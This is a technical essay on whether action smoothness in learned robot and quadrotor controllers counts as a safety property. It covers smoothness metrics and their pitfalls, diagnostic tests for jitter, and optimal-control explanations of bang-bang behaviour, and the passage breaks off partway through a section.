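# Action smoothness as a safety property of learned controllers

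## Learned controllers, smooth actions and what a safety claim would mean

A controller's actions are smooth if the commands it sends to a machine change little from one step to the next, and in particular if they contain little rapid back-and-forth. Controllers trained by machine learning often send jittery commands to motors, or jump between the largest and smallest command the motor accepts. Researchers have developed many ways of making such controllers smoother, and they often present the result as a gain in safety as well as in efficiency. Whether smoother commands improve safety depends on what the controller drives and what could go wrong.

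### The control loop

A quadrotor is a drone with four propellers, each driven by its own motor. It climbs by speeding up all four and tilts or turns by speeding up some and slowing others. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a quadrotor that won an autonomous racing competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and beat three human world champions.

The drone's camera takes 90 images a second. An inertial sensor measures acceleration 1,000 times a second and rotation 2,000 times a second. Software merges these readings into an estimate of the drone's state, which is its position, speed and tilt. A small neural network turns that estimate into four numbers, one command per motor. The network is the policy, the learned function from what the machine observes to its next command, and the four numbers are the action. Electronics convert the action into motor power, the propellers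 change speed, the drone moves, and the sensors take their next readings. The policy sends 500 actions a second, which is its control rate.

Many racing drones have a conventional controller between the network and the motors. The network outputs a desired total thrust and rate of rotation, and the controller converts these into motor commands. Bahnam and colleagues removed this controller, so a motor command can go from 0 to 100% in a single two-millisecond step, and only the motor itself softens the jump.

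The motor softens jumps in its command a good deal. In the simulation model that Bahnam and colleagues used for training, a motor needs about 25 milliseconds, or 12 to 13 control steps, to cover 63% of the distance to a new commanded speed. If the policy flipped one command between 0 and 100% at every step, the modelled motor speed would ripple by only about 4% of its range. The drone could look fairly steady in the air while that motor received 500 full-range jumps a second.

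The loop also contains delay. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a real robot keeps moving while its sensors measure, its computer calculates and its motors respond. In their tests on simulated robots, two standard learning algorithms learned well with no delay but failed when the delay grew. For the racing drone, Bahnam and colleagues simulated an image delay of 17 milliseconds, in which the drone covers nearly half a metre at its top speed of 28 metres per second. Their software compensates by projecting the old reading forward. Without such a correction, a policy that reacts strongly to each reading is responding to where the drone used to be, so it easily overshoots.

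### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, usually in simulation, where a crash does no damage. After each action the simulator computes a reward, a number that scores what just happened according to a formula the designer wrote. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) trained another racing quadrotor with a three-part formula. The reward rose when the drone got closer to the next gate and when it passed through the gate near its centre, and fell when the drone rotated too fast.

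The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one complete trial. Most algorithms discount later rewards. In SkyDreamer, each further step multiplies a reward by 0.997, so at 90 actions a second, a reward 3.7 seconds away counts for a little over a third of its full value. Training changes the network to raise its expected return. Nothing in the three-part formula rewards small changes in command, and the standard training procedure often produced policies that ran the motors fully on or fully off. Verraest and colleagues had to add a separate term for smoothness.

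Many of these algorithms train two networks together. The actor is the policy and chooses actions. The critic estimates the return that will follow from a given state, or from a given action in that state. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) explains that in a common family of algorithms, each update moves the actor's output in the direction that increases the critic's estimate. If that direction changes erratically from one state to the next, the actor learns erratic actions. After training, the critic is no longer used, and the actor alone flies the drone.

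### Smooth actions and smooth policies

Action smoothness is a property of the sequence of commands a policy generates. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term this way whether or not the policy's sensors are noisy. They measure it with a smoothness score, which weights each frequency in the action signal by its amplitude, so a lower score means smoother actions. Designers shape the commands through the policy, so Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, trained for two properties of the policy that later work has treated separately.

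Temporal smoothness means that the policy's output changes little between successive states the machine actually passes through. Spatial smoothness means that the output changes little for any small change of input, including noise. When the racing drone flies level at top speed, it moves about 5.6 centimetres between one action and the next, and a temporally smooth policy gives nearly the same motor commands at both points. If the drone's estimated tilt at one of those points is wrong by half a degree, a spatially smooth policy barely changes its commands. A policy that is smooth only along the drone's usual path might change them sharply, because the drone never tilts that way on this stretch and so training did not smooth the policy's response to that tilt.

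*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) shows the same thing with a pendulum that a motor must swing upright. On a map of the pendulum's angles and speeds, an unconstrained policy has borders where the command changes sharply. These sharp changes are optimal when the readings are exact, but near a border, a small error in position or speed makes the policy send a drastically different command. Limiting the policy's sensitivity is the remedy, but a strict enough limit rules out the best swing-up policy, because that policy is not smooth.

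Measuring sensitivity requires the Jacobian, a table in which each entry gives the rate at which one output changes as one input changes. Bahnam and colleagues describe their simulated drone's state with seventeen numbers, so a policy that read those numbers and set four motors would have a Jacobian with 68 entries. The norm, or size, of the Jacobian at a given input is the greatest change in output per unit of input change, across all directions in which the input could move.

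The Lipschitz constant extends this from one point to the whole function. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024) gives the usual definition, in which a function is L-Lipschitz if the distance between two outputs never exceeds L times the distance between the corresponding inputs. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest such L. If a tilt error of 0.01 radians changes a motor command by 0.2, and no other pair of inputs gives a higher ratio, the constant is 0.2 / 0.01 = 20.

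That figure depends on the units. In degrees, the same policy has a constant of about 0.35. It also depends on the scale of the actions. In *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026), commands run from −1 to 1 and correspond to motor speeds between half and one and a half times the hovering speed, so a change of 0.1 means 5% of hovering speed. In SkyDreamer, commands run from 0 to 1 and cover the full range of motor power, so the same change means a tenth of full power.

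### Splitting motion from noise

Ahn and colleagues connect the two kinds of smoothness to the commands with one inequality. Write s for the true state, ε for the sensor noise, o = s + ε for what the policy receives, a for the action and J for the Jacobian. Then

‖da/dt‖ ≤ ‖J(o) · ds/dt‖ + ‖J(o)‖ · ‖dε/dt‖

The left side is the rate at which the action changes. The first term on the right is the part due to the machine's own motion. It multiplies the Jacobian by the state's actual velocity, so only sensitivity in the direction of travel counts, and temporal smoothness keeps it small. The second term is the most that noise can add. The direction of the noise isn't known in advance, so this term multiplies the policy's sensitivity in its worst direction by the rate at which the noise changes. Spatial smoothness keeps it small. The bound follows from the chain rule, which splits the change of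 action into a motion part and a noise part, and the triangle inequality.

Suppose a policy has one command and two inputs, with a sensitivity of 0.1 to the first input and 20 to the second. The drone's motion changes the first input by 3 units a second and doesn't affect the second. In a simulator with perfect sensors, the policy looks smooth because its command changes at only 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 per second. On hardware, noise that changes the second input by 0.5 units a second can add up to 20 × 0.5 = 10 per second, so the command could change more than thirty times as fast.

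Even small noise can change quickly. If each reading carries a fresh random error of typical size 0.01, successive errors differ by about 0.014, so at 500 readings a second the error changes at about 7 per second. *LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) names observation noise and the policy's own lack of smoothness as the two fundamental causes of fluctuating actions. The second term of the inequality multiplies the two, so better sensors and a less sensitive policy can partly substitute for each other.

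Ahn and colleagues also give a looser bound, which applies the worst-direction sensitivity to the machine's own motion too. In the example, it allows a rate of 20 × (3 + 0.5) = 70, where the tighter bound allows 10.3. Most methods that restrict a policy's sensitivity in every direction work by reducing the looser bound, so they may suppress reactions that the task needs. This is the argument for CATS, a training method from the same paper that penalises changes only along the machine's path. Both bounds assume that the policy acts only on its current observation. SkyDreamer's policy also carries a memory from step to step, and a change in that memory can change the action.

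### Why jitter worries engineers

Bang-bang control switches each action between its extreme values only, as a household thermostat does when it runs a furnace either at full power or not at all. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) found that learned policies often settle into this pattern even when they can choose values in between, and that it is the best possible strategy for some tasks.

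Switching between extreme actions can also make a controller perform badly. Mysore and colleagues built a toy problem with no noise or complicated physics, in which a policy sees its distance from a target and should move by exactly that distance. Trained policies instead came close to using only two actions. If the permitted moves run from −1 to 1 and the target is 0.2 away, a policy that always moves the full 1 overshoots by 0.8, moves back by 1 to where it started, and repeats this without ever reaching the target.

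The problems reported on real machines are heat, wear and loss of control. Verraest and colleagues note that policies close to bang-bang can be optimal in simulation but still overheat real motors or burn them out. Their simulated drone has equations for position, rotation and propeller speed but none for temperature, so overheating could not reduce the return. Mysore and colleagues report that an earlier learned flight controller, which tracked its targets decently in simulation, produced oscillations that overheated the drone's motors or even made the drone unflyable. Ibarz and colleagues warn that jerky motion from random exploration during training may damage gearboxes and actuators in robots with gears.

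### What would make smoothness a safety property

Three claims link smoothness with safety, and they do not all point the same way.

The most common claim is that smoothness lowers physical risk. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a typical example, says that smooth trajectories are essential to reliable quadrotor control because they improve stability and reduce mechanical stress. It adds that a policy without erratic commands should transfer better to drones with different dynamics.

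Another claim is that smooth motion makes a machine easier for people to predict. Someone standing beside a robot arm judges where it will be in half a second from how it is moving now, and abrupt changes make that guess less accurate. This is somewhat plausible, but an arm can still move smoothly to a place nobody expected.

The last claim is an argument against smoothing, that it hides failures. Shaking, noise and heat can be the first signs that a sensor is failing or that a policy is operating in conditions it was never trained on. A filter or a training penalty may remove these signs without fixing the underlying problem.

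None of these is yet a checkable safety claim. Such a claim would need to name a hazard, a way to measure it, and a test that the controller could fail. Ibarz and colleagues give a simple example in their work on walking robots. The hazard is a fall, and they measure the roll and pitch of the robot's body as a rough indication of balance. They set limits on both, and a robot that stays within them throughout training has stayed upright. A smoothness score has no built-in link to a hazard because it describes only the commands, and the hazard lies in what those commands cause.

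Action smoothness is sometimes closely linked to a hazard. Fast switching, for example, heats motors by a known mechanism, so one would expect the smoothness score to be useful evidence about whether a motor will overheat in flight. An engineer can check this by measuring motor temperature over repeated flights with a jittery policy and a smooth one, and comparing the results with a limit fixed beforehand.

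Other hazards are linked to action smoothness less directly and with less certainty. The racing drone in *MonoRace* crashed several times because hard manoeuvres and vibration pushed its accelerometer past its 16 g limit, after which its position estimate went wrong. Smoother commands might have helped if they had reduced the vibration, but they might equally have made little difference, since the controller could still produce thrusts of up to 7 g. Finding out would require a test that counted saturated accelerometer readings or crashes.

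In one race, the same drone was lapping slower competitors when it flew into another team's drone because it could not detect other drones. A perfect smoothness score would not have prevented the collision. If the drone had detected the other one at the last moment, it would have needed a large, sudden change of command to avoid it.

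## Measuring smoothness and what the scores leave out

A smoothness measure turns a log of commands or movements into one number. Researchers use at least half a dozen of these measures, and two of them can rank the same two policies in opposite orders. In the formulas below, a_t is the action at step t, T is the number of actions in the log and f_s is the control rate.

### Differences between successive actions

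The simplest measure is the mean action difference, the average of

|a_t − a_(t−1)|

over all steps. It detects how far the command moves per step, but not whether it keeps reversing. A command that flips between 0.50 and 0.51 at every step has a mean difference of 0.01, and so does one that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over 100 steps.

The second difference separates these two cases:

a_(t+1) − 2a_t + a_(t−1)

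The second difference is zero for the steady climb and 0.02 in size for the flipping command. In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) penalise both the first and second differences when they train robot arms.

The third difference, a_(t+2) − 3a_(t+1) + 3a_t − a_(t−1), reacts even more strongly to fast reversals. *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to compute what it calls jerk, and reports the standard deviation. Strictly, jerk is the rate of change of a machine's acceleration, so the name fits only if the actions are position targets that the machine follows closely. If the action is an acceleration, its first difference gives the jerk. "Jerk" scores from two papers may therefore measure different quantities.

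### Measures based on frequency

The Fourier transform rewrites the log as a sum of sine waves, each with a frequency f_i and a size M_i. The highest frequency it can show is half the control rate, called the Nyquist frequency. One measure is the share of energy above a chosen frequency f_c:

(sum of M_i² for all f_i above f_c) / (sum of all M_i²)

The high-frequency share detects fast content whatever the overall size of the signal. In *Athena-WBC* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, a policy trained without smoothness penalties in its reward had a larger high-frequency share than the standard policy on 4,309 of 4,319 motion clips. Because the formula squares each component's size, a ripple one tenth as large as a slow movement contributes only about 1% of the energy, so a large slow movement can hide it.

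Mysore and colleagues wanted a measure that covers the whole spectrum. Earlier work had looked for a tall peak at a high frequency, but the signals from their neural networks often had no distinct peak, only moderate activity at many frequencies. Their score adds everything up, with each wave weighted by its frequency:

Sm = (2 / (n · f_s)) · Σ M_i · f_i

Here n is the number of frequency components. The score and the action difference can move in opposite directions. *POISE* (2026) reports both for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Adding the penalties of Mysore and colleagues to training lowered the average score from 2.65 to 1.71, but the root-mean-square action difference rose slightly, from 0.95 to 0.96.

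### Why scores from different papers do not compare

*POISE* also uses a frequency-weighted score, but writes it as

sm = (2 / T²) · Σ f · |â_f|

with f in cycles per episode and |â_f| the raw magnitude of the Fourier transform. This magnitude grows with the length of the log. A sine wave of size A has a raw magnitude of A · T/2.

The formula of Mysore and colleagues can be rewritten for comparison with the *POISE* score. A log of T actions has about T/2 frequency components, and i cycles per episode equals i · f_s / T in hertz, so the formula becomes (4 / T²) · Σ i · M_i. Mysore and colleagues define M_i only as the amplitude of the component, which could mean its raw magnitude or the actual size of the wave. If it means the raw magnitude, the result is twice the *POISE* score. If it means the size of the wave, the result is 4/T times the *POISE* score, or 1/250 of it for an episode of 1,000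 steps. In that case the score also depends on the length of the recording, and a steady ripple logged for twice as long scores half as much.

Even papers that print the same formula can report very different scores. On Pendulum, a standard test task, Mysore and colleagues report a score of 0.0093 for PPO, a common learning algorithm, without any smoothing. *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (Christmann, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.77, about 80 times as much. The trained policies were not the same, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in smoothness. But Pendulum episodes last T = 200 steps, and an unstated factor of T/2 = 100 would produce a gap of about this size.

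*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) divides by N − 1, while Mysore and colleagues divide by n, but the difference hardly matters for a long log. Policies can be compared safely when they are scored by the same code, on the same task, with the same action scale, control rate and log length. The ratio of two such scores doesn't depend on the normalisation.

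### A fast ripple and a slow swing

Suppose a controller sends 100 actions a second, each an acceleration. One policy adds a ripple of size 0.1 m/s² at 40 Hz, and another adds a swing of size 1 m/s² at 1 Hz. Size times frequency is 4 for the ripple (0.1 × 40) and 1 for the swing (1 × 1), so the ripple scores four times worse.

The order is reversed for speed. An acceleration that follows a sine wave of amplitude A and frequency f produces a speed of amplitude A / (2πf), which is 0.0004 metres per second for the ripple and 0.16 for the swing. The swing is therefore 400 times as fast, and because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, it has 160,000 times the kinetic energy for the same moving mass. The differences below are root-mean-square values.

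| Measure | Ripple (0.1 at 40 Hz) | Swing (1 at 1 Hz) | Ripple ÷ swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First difference | 0.13 | 0.044 | 3 |
| Second difference | 0.26 | 0.0028 | 92 |
| Third difference | 0.49 | 0.00018 | 2,800 |
| Size × frequency | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Peak speed (m/s) | 0.0004 | 0.16 | 1/400 |

The score therefore tracks wear and heat better than it tracks collision energy. Fast reversals make a motor work without moving the machine anywhere, while the damage in a collision depends on mass and speed. (A frame that resonates near 40 Hz would amplify the ripple, but it would have to do so enormously to close a gap of 400.)

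Even heat is only loosely related to the smoothness score. In the test flights of Mysore and colleagues, an older learned controller scored 0.0043 and drew 22.9 amps on average, while policies trained with both of their penalties scored 0.00016 and drew 4.9. Between these extremes, a lower score did not always mean less current. A conventional controller scored 0.0004 and drew 8.1 amps, while policies trained for temporal smoothness alone scored 0.0011 and drew slightly less, 7.6 amps.

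### Measures of the motion itself

Other measures use the machine's movement. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) computes the jerk of a robot arm's hand as the third derivative of the hand's position. Jerk depends heavily on speed. An arm that follows the same path in twice the time has one eighth of the jerk at each point, so a slow policy can score as smooth even if it hesitates throughout.

Balasubramanian, Melendez-Calderon and colleagues, in *On the analysis of movement smoothness*, looked for measures that do not depend on a movement's size or duration, mainly to assess patients after a stroke. One is the log dimensionless jerk, where D is the duration, v the speed and v_peak its maximum:

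LDLJ = −ln( (D³ / v_peak²) · ∫ |d²v/dt²|² dt )

(Their printed formula has D⁵, but the units cancel only with D³.) Its weakness is measurement noise, which the derivatives amplify. Noise can distort the result badly even when the signal is 100 times stronger, whereas their preferred measure, the spectral arc length or SPARC, holds up when the signal is only 10 times stronger:

SPARC = −∫₀^ωc √( (1/ωc)² + (dV̂/dω)² ) dω, with V̂(ω) = V(ω) / V(0)

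V is the magnitude of the speed's spectrum at each frequency ω. The calculation divides the spectrum by its value at zero frequency, measures the length of the resulting curve up to a cut-off ωc, and negates the result. A single clean reach has one hump of speed and a simple spectrum, so the curve is short. Stopping and restarting adds bumps, which lengthen the curve. A healthy person reaching from one point to another scores about −1.6, and more negative values mean less smooth movement.

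The cut-off is the frequency above which the spectrum stays below a threshold, capped at an upper limit. *Older Adult Movement Assessment Through Rehabilitation Software for Upper Limb Exoskeleton* uses the recommended settings, a threshold of 0.05 and a limit of 20 Hz. These suit human arms but exclude the 40 Hz ripple. If the ripple accompanied the swing, it would still be excluded with a 50 Hz limit, because its contribution to speed is far below the threshold.

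*Estimating Movement Smoothness From Inertial Measurement Units* argues that SPARC is valid only for velocity, and that several studies have wrongly applied it to acceleration. SPARC also fails when a rhythmic movement is scored as a whole, because 20 identical repetitions score worse than 10. For a walking robot, an engineer would have to split the log into strides and average their scores.

Within these limits, SPARC can detect behaviour that success rates miss. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested policies that pushed a bowl across a table, and computed SPARC for the approach before first contact. One policy's scores ranged from −2.72 (smoothest) to −11.13 (least smooth), and both of those runs succeeded. In the smoothest run, the arm touched the bowl almost at once and finished in 4 seconds, while in the least smooth it moved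 back and forth above the bowl and took 15. They also counted velocity peaks, the number of times the speed rises to a maximum and falls again. Peaks are easy to explain and count, but Balasubramanian and colleagues found the count insensitive and easily distorted by noise.

### What to log

An engineer should log three signals separately on a common clock: the policy's raw output, the command sent after any clipping, filtering or interpolation, and the measured motion. A filter can make the sent command smooth while the raw output oscillates even more than before, as Christmann and colleagues point out. The motors then smooth the motion further, as on the racing drone.

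Papers don't always measure smoothness at the same point in the control pipeline. *ODEAction* (2026) scores the commands as they leave the network, excluding interpolated commands and filtered robot measurements. *Frequency-Guided Action Diffusion via Sub-Frequency Manifold Traversal* (2026) reports one measure for the predicted commands and another, jerk, for the executed motion.

The logging rate also affects the score. If a sensor records the 40 Hz ripple only 50 times a second, the ripple appears in the log as a 10 Hz wave, and its size times frequency falls from 4 to 1. The log needs more than two samples per cycle of the fastest vibration of interest.

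The policy must also run during testing as it will in deployment. Many policies output a probability distribution over actions. The training algorithm draws a random action from it at every step, but researchers often evaluate only the mean action. If the mean stays constant and each draw adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, successive actions typically differ by √2 × 0.1, or about 0.14, yet the mean alone would get a perfect smoothness score. Zhang and colleagues identify independent draws as a cause of inconsistent motion in robot arms that learn on hardware. If the machine will draw its actions at random or keep learning after deployment, the log should contain the drawn actions.

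### Noise, bad episodes and failed tasks

Each test should be run both with and without realistic sensor noise, because noise can change which policy is smoothest. *POISE* compares several training methods on a simulated lunar lander, where a lower score means smoother control. Without noise, PAVE, the method from *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field*, scored nearly the same as the penalties of Mysore and colleagues, 0.70 to 0.72. With random errors of up to a tenth of each reading's normal spread, PAVE scored 2.16 and the penalties 1.46. PAVE with noise was therefore rougher than a policy trained without any smoothing and tested without noise, which scored 1.58.

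Averages hide bad episodes. If 99 episodes score 0.1 and one scores 5, the mean is only 0.15. *Is Success All You Need?* reports the 95th percentile of jerk as well as the mean, which is better, but the percentile would also miss that one episode. A report used for a safety decision should include the worst episode, the worst short stretch within it, and the worst single motor. The tests should also include disturbances. Christmann and colleagues saw unsmoothed policies for a four-legged robot produce sudden bursts of oscillation when someone lifted the robot or flipped it over, and these bursts would not appear in a log of ordinary walking.

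A smoothness score also means little without the task result. On a simulated hand that turns a cube, the smoothest policy in the benchmark by Christmann and colleagues scored 0.09, against 1.82 for the ordinary policy. Its return was 166 against 5,025, so it had barely learned the task. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) deals with this by counting failed episodes in which the robot hardly moves. *ODEAction* computes smoothness only on successful episodes, which excludes idle failures but also any violent ones. Reporting successful and failed episodes separately, with the number of each, would be safer.

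Success rates alone are not enough either. In *RoboEval* (2025), two policies packed a box at similar success rates (54% and 48%), but the more successful one had four times the jerk of the other.

Smoother motion is not always better. *Shades of Success* (2026) asked people to rate 15 attempts at each of several tasks. On the task of inserting a peg in a hole, attempts with lower jerk tended to get worse ratings (a correlation of −0.55), because the raters preferred attempts that lined the peg up precisely. The sample is small, but the explanation is plausible.

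*From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) found smoothness more useful on a similar task. Five measures of the predicted path, including jerk and spectral power, were so closely correlated that they amounted to one smoothness score. That score could rank successive versions of the same kind of policy by how well they inserted a part, before they ran on the robot. It could not compare different kinds of policy, and none of the study's 67 measures tracked how often the robot picked up the part. Grasps probably fail at first contact, which the recorded observations used for scoring do not reproduce.

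## Finding out why a controller jitters or jumps between its limits

Two controllers with the same smoothness score can jitter for different reasons, and a remedy that works for one may not help the other. Five causes are common, and an engineer can test for each. The table lists the tests that take the least effort first. The tests for noise and missing dynamics use the trained policy as it is, while the tests of the reward and control rate require retraining. Several causes can act at once, so a positive result on one test doesn't rule out the other causes.

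| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration noise left on | Compare mean and randomly drawn actions on the same recorded observations, then run with the noise off | The jitter disappears with the noise |
| Over-sensitive policy reacting to sensor noise | Hold the machine still with its motors disconnected and record the commands | The commands still fluctuate |
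| Delays or dynamics missing from the simulator | Add the measured delay or motor lag to the simulator and rerun the same policy | The jitter appears in simulation |
| Reward that makes extreme actions optimal | Retrain with a small cost on squared actions | Extreme actions fade and the original return falls |
| Control rate much faster than the machine | Retrain with each action held for several steps | The jitter shrinks and the return holds |

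### A target 0.3 away

In the toy problem of Mysore and colleagues, the policy observes the error e, its distance from a target, and picks an action a between −1 and 1. The next error is e − a.

If the error is 0.3, an action of 0.3 removes it in one step. A policy that uses only −1 and 1 alternates between errors of 0.3 and −0.7 forever. From any starting error e between 0 and 1, it alternates between e and e − 1, so the average size of its error is 0.5.

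Any reward that falls as the error grows therefore favours the graded policy. Mysore and colleagues suspect that their trained policies still came close to the two-valued one because they learned to oscillate early in training, and the algorithms failed to leave that local optimum. An irregularly shaped critic can have a similar effect. So a policy's jumping between its limits doesn't prove that the reward favours jumping.

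### Exploration noise left on

During training, many algorithms add random noise to each action so that the policy can learn what different actions do. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hollenstein, 2022) notes that researchers typically keep the scale of this noise constant during training, and finds that reducing it over time generally helps. If the noise stays on after training, the commands jitter however good the policy is.

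Suppose the toy policy is ideal except for a random error of typical size 0.1 added to each action. Each action then misses the target by about 0.1, and the next action corrects the miss. Successive actions typically differ by √6 × 0.1, or about 0.24. Even the mean actions differ by about 0.14, because the policy is still reacting to earlier noise. The test therefore needs a run with the noise off as well as a comparison on recorded observations.

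*Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of the mean action and the noise in a policy controlling a simulated pair of legs driven by 80 muscles. The trained policy sent 89% of its commands within 5% of a limit. Removing the noise on the same states still left 84% there, so the mean action was itself extreme. Keeping the noise but moving the mean to the middle of the range gave 78%. Removing only one cause would therefore have changed little, because the other was enough to put most commands near a limit.

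The run with the noise off should be done in simulation first. When He and colleagues switched off the noise in another version of this policy, its average return fell from 13,829 to 899, because the policy had learned to walk only with the noise on.

A good published score doesn't rule out this cause, because the score may come from tests that used only the mean action, as those by Ahn and colleagues did.

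### An over-sensitive policy reacting to noise

With the machine clamped and its motors disconnected, the true state is constant. Any change in the policy's output must come from the sensors, provided exploration noise is off and the policy has no memory. If the policy has a sensitivity of 20 and the sensor error is typically 0.005, the command varies by about 0.1.

Because the machine is at rest, this test leaves out the vibration that running motors add to the readings. It also covers only one state, and a policy that switches abruptly between commands at certain states can be steady in one position and jitter in another. An engineer should repeat the test in several positions and add noise recorded during real operation.

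A simulator allows a more complete test because it knows the true state s as well as the noisy observation o. If π is the policy, the change in command from one step to the next splits exactly into two parts:

a_(t+1) − a_t = [π(s_(t+1)) − π(s_t)] + [n_(t+1) − n_t], where n_t = π(o_t) − π(s_t)

The first bracket is the policy's response to the machine's motion, and the second is its response to sensor noise. This is a step-by-step version of the split that Ahn and colleagues make in continuous time. If the second bracket is much larger than the first over a whole episode, the policy is too sensitive given how noisy its sensors are.

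One common source of sensitivity is the network's last layer, which often uses tanh to squeeze its input into the range −1 to 1. A network that multiplies a tracking error by 300 before this step turns an error of 0.01 into 99.5% of full command, and an error of −0.01 into the same command in the opposite direction. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* describes this overreaction to small errors. But its simulated aircraft also showed ten seconds of switching while the last layer was not saturated, so counting saturated outputs can't replace the noise test.

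### Delays and dynamics missing from the simulator

A delay of one step is enough to ruin the ideal toy policy. Suppose that the policy still sets its action equal to the error it observes, but the reading is one step old. If the error has been 0.3 for two steps, the sequence runs

0.3, 0, −0.3, −0.3, 0, 0.3, 0.3, 0, ...

and never settles. If the policy responds half as strongly, the oscillation dies out. It also stops if the policy receives its own last action as an input, because it can then work out the current error by subtracting that action from the old reading. The delay had made the observation incomplete. *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (2021) lists partial observation among the underlying causes of oscillation, together with random sampling and the complexity of the learned function.

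The pattern in the log can help identify the cause. The delayed policy repeats every six steps, the two-valued policy flips at every step, and independent sensor noise has no regular period. If an oscillation keeps a steady period when the noise is low and slows down when an engineer adds a known extra delay, it probably comes from the timing of the loop.

Mysore and colleagues show that smoothness in simulation can be a very poor guide to smoothness in flight. In simulation, their policies trained for temporal smoothness alone were five times smoother than a conventional controller, with a score of 0.000056 against 0.00029. In flight, they were nearly three times rougher.

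That comparison can't separate the effects of missing dynamics from those of sensor noise, because the real drone has both. They can be separated by adding each measured effect (delay, motor lag, noise) to the simulator on its own and rerunning the same policy each time. A suspected cause already in the simulator can also be tested by removing or changing it. He and colleagues first suspected that the slow response of the simulated muscles caused the switching. They trained policies without this lag, and others with equal lags for tensing and relaxing. The share of commands near a limit stayed between 87% and 89%, which ruled out the muscles' slow response as the cause.

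A filter added after training also introduces dynamics that the policy was not trained on. When Mysore and colleagues added filters to a trained policy in the toy problem, some caused overshoot and oscillation, and one caused a complete loss of control.

### When extreme actions are optimal

Sometimes a policy jumps between its limits because that earns the most reward. Pontryagin's maximum principle, from optimal control theory, shows when to expect this by giving a condition that the best sequence of actions must satisfy at every instant. Seyde and colleagues used it to explain the behaviour of learned policies. Stanford's *Pontryagin’s Minimum Principle (PMP); computational methods* (2026) covers the same cases with the signs reversed, since it minimises a cost.

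Let the action a lie between −1 and 1, and let it affect the machine's state s in proportion to its size:

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s) · a

Here f(s) describes how the state changes without any action, and g(s) describes how strongly the action affects it. The aim is to maximise the total over time of r(s) − c(a), the reward for the state minus a penalty for the action.

The principle uses a quantity p, called the costate, which is the future reward that a small change in the present state would add. It combines the immediate and the future effects in one expression, the Hamiltonian:

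H = r(s) − c(a) + p · (f(s) + g(s) · a)

At every instant, the optimal action is the one that makes H largest. The terms r(s) and p · f(s) do not contain a, so they cannot affect the choice. Write q for p · g(s), the future reward gained per unit of action. The optimal action is then the one that maximises

q · a − c(a)

If there is no action cost, c(a) = 0 and only q · a remains. This is a straight line in a, so its highest point is at one end of the range, which results in bang-bang control. The best action is 1 when q is positive and −1 when q is negative, however small q is.

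**A cost on the absolute action.** If c(a) = |a|, the expression is (q − 1) · a for positive actions and (q + 1) · a for negative ones. It is largest at the upper limit if q is above 1, at the lower limit if q is below −1, and at 0 if q is in between, so the result is bang-off-bang control.

**A cost on the squared action.** If c(a) = a², the expression is q · a − a², which peaks where its derivative, q − 2a, is zero. The best action is therefore q/2, or the nearest limit if q/2 falls outside the range. The command now varies smoothly with q between the limits and reaches one only when q is large in magnitude.

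| Value of a push, q | No cost | Absolute cost | Squared cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top two rows explain much of the trouble with noise. A tiny change in q reverses the whole command when action has no cost, but moves it by only 0.1 under the squared cost. A very small cost still leaves the policy close to bang-bang. With c(a) = k · a², the best action is q/(2k), so if k is 0.01, the best action is full power for any q above 0.02.

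The argument assumes continuous time. It applies to discrete steps only under extra conditions, which a choice between two values doesn't meet. Seyde and colleagues still found that the steps in their tests were short enough for the argument to be a good guide. In the toy problem the steps are too long, because one action can carry the policy past the target.

### Optimal switching is not the same as jitter

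Bang-bang control can be optimal with very few switches. The course notes *Time-optimal control* work through the example of an object that must reach a target and stop there as fast as possible, using an acceleration between −1 and 1. In this problem q is linear in time, so it crosses zero at most once, and the best plan is to push fully one way and then fully the other. From position 1 and speed 1, the switch comes after 2.2 seconds and the object stops at the target after about 3.4 seconds.

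The simulated controller in the notes switches at 2.2 seconds, but close to the target it starts switching again very fast, which is called chattering, and the simulation slows almost to a halt. In theory, the controller should switch only once. But the simulated object never lands exactly on the line where the command should change, so it keeps crossing the line and the controller keeps switching.

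The principle doesn't select an action when q stays at exactly zero for a while, because every action then gives the same H if there is no action cost. This typically happens when the controller is holding still at a target, where a push in either direction gains nothing. A policy that can output only two values must then switch back and forth between them to hold its position.

### Policies that can only choose extremes

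In 2021, Seyde and colleagues tested how much learned policies need action values between the limits. They used four quite different learning algorithms. PPO, SAC and MPO learn from measured states, while DreamerV2 learns a model of its surroundings from images. Each normally draws its actions from a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve over a continuous range. Seyde and colleagues trained a second version of each that could choose only the smallest or largest value of every action.

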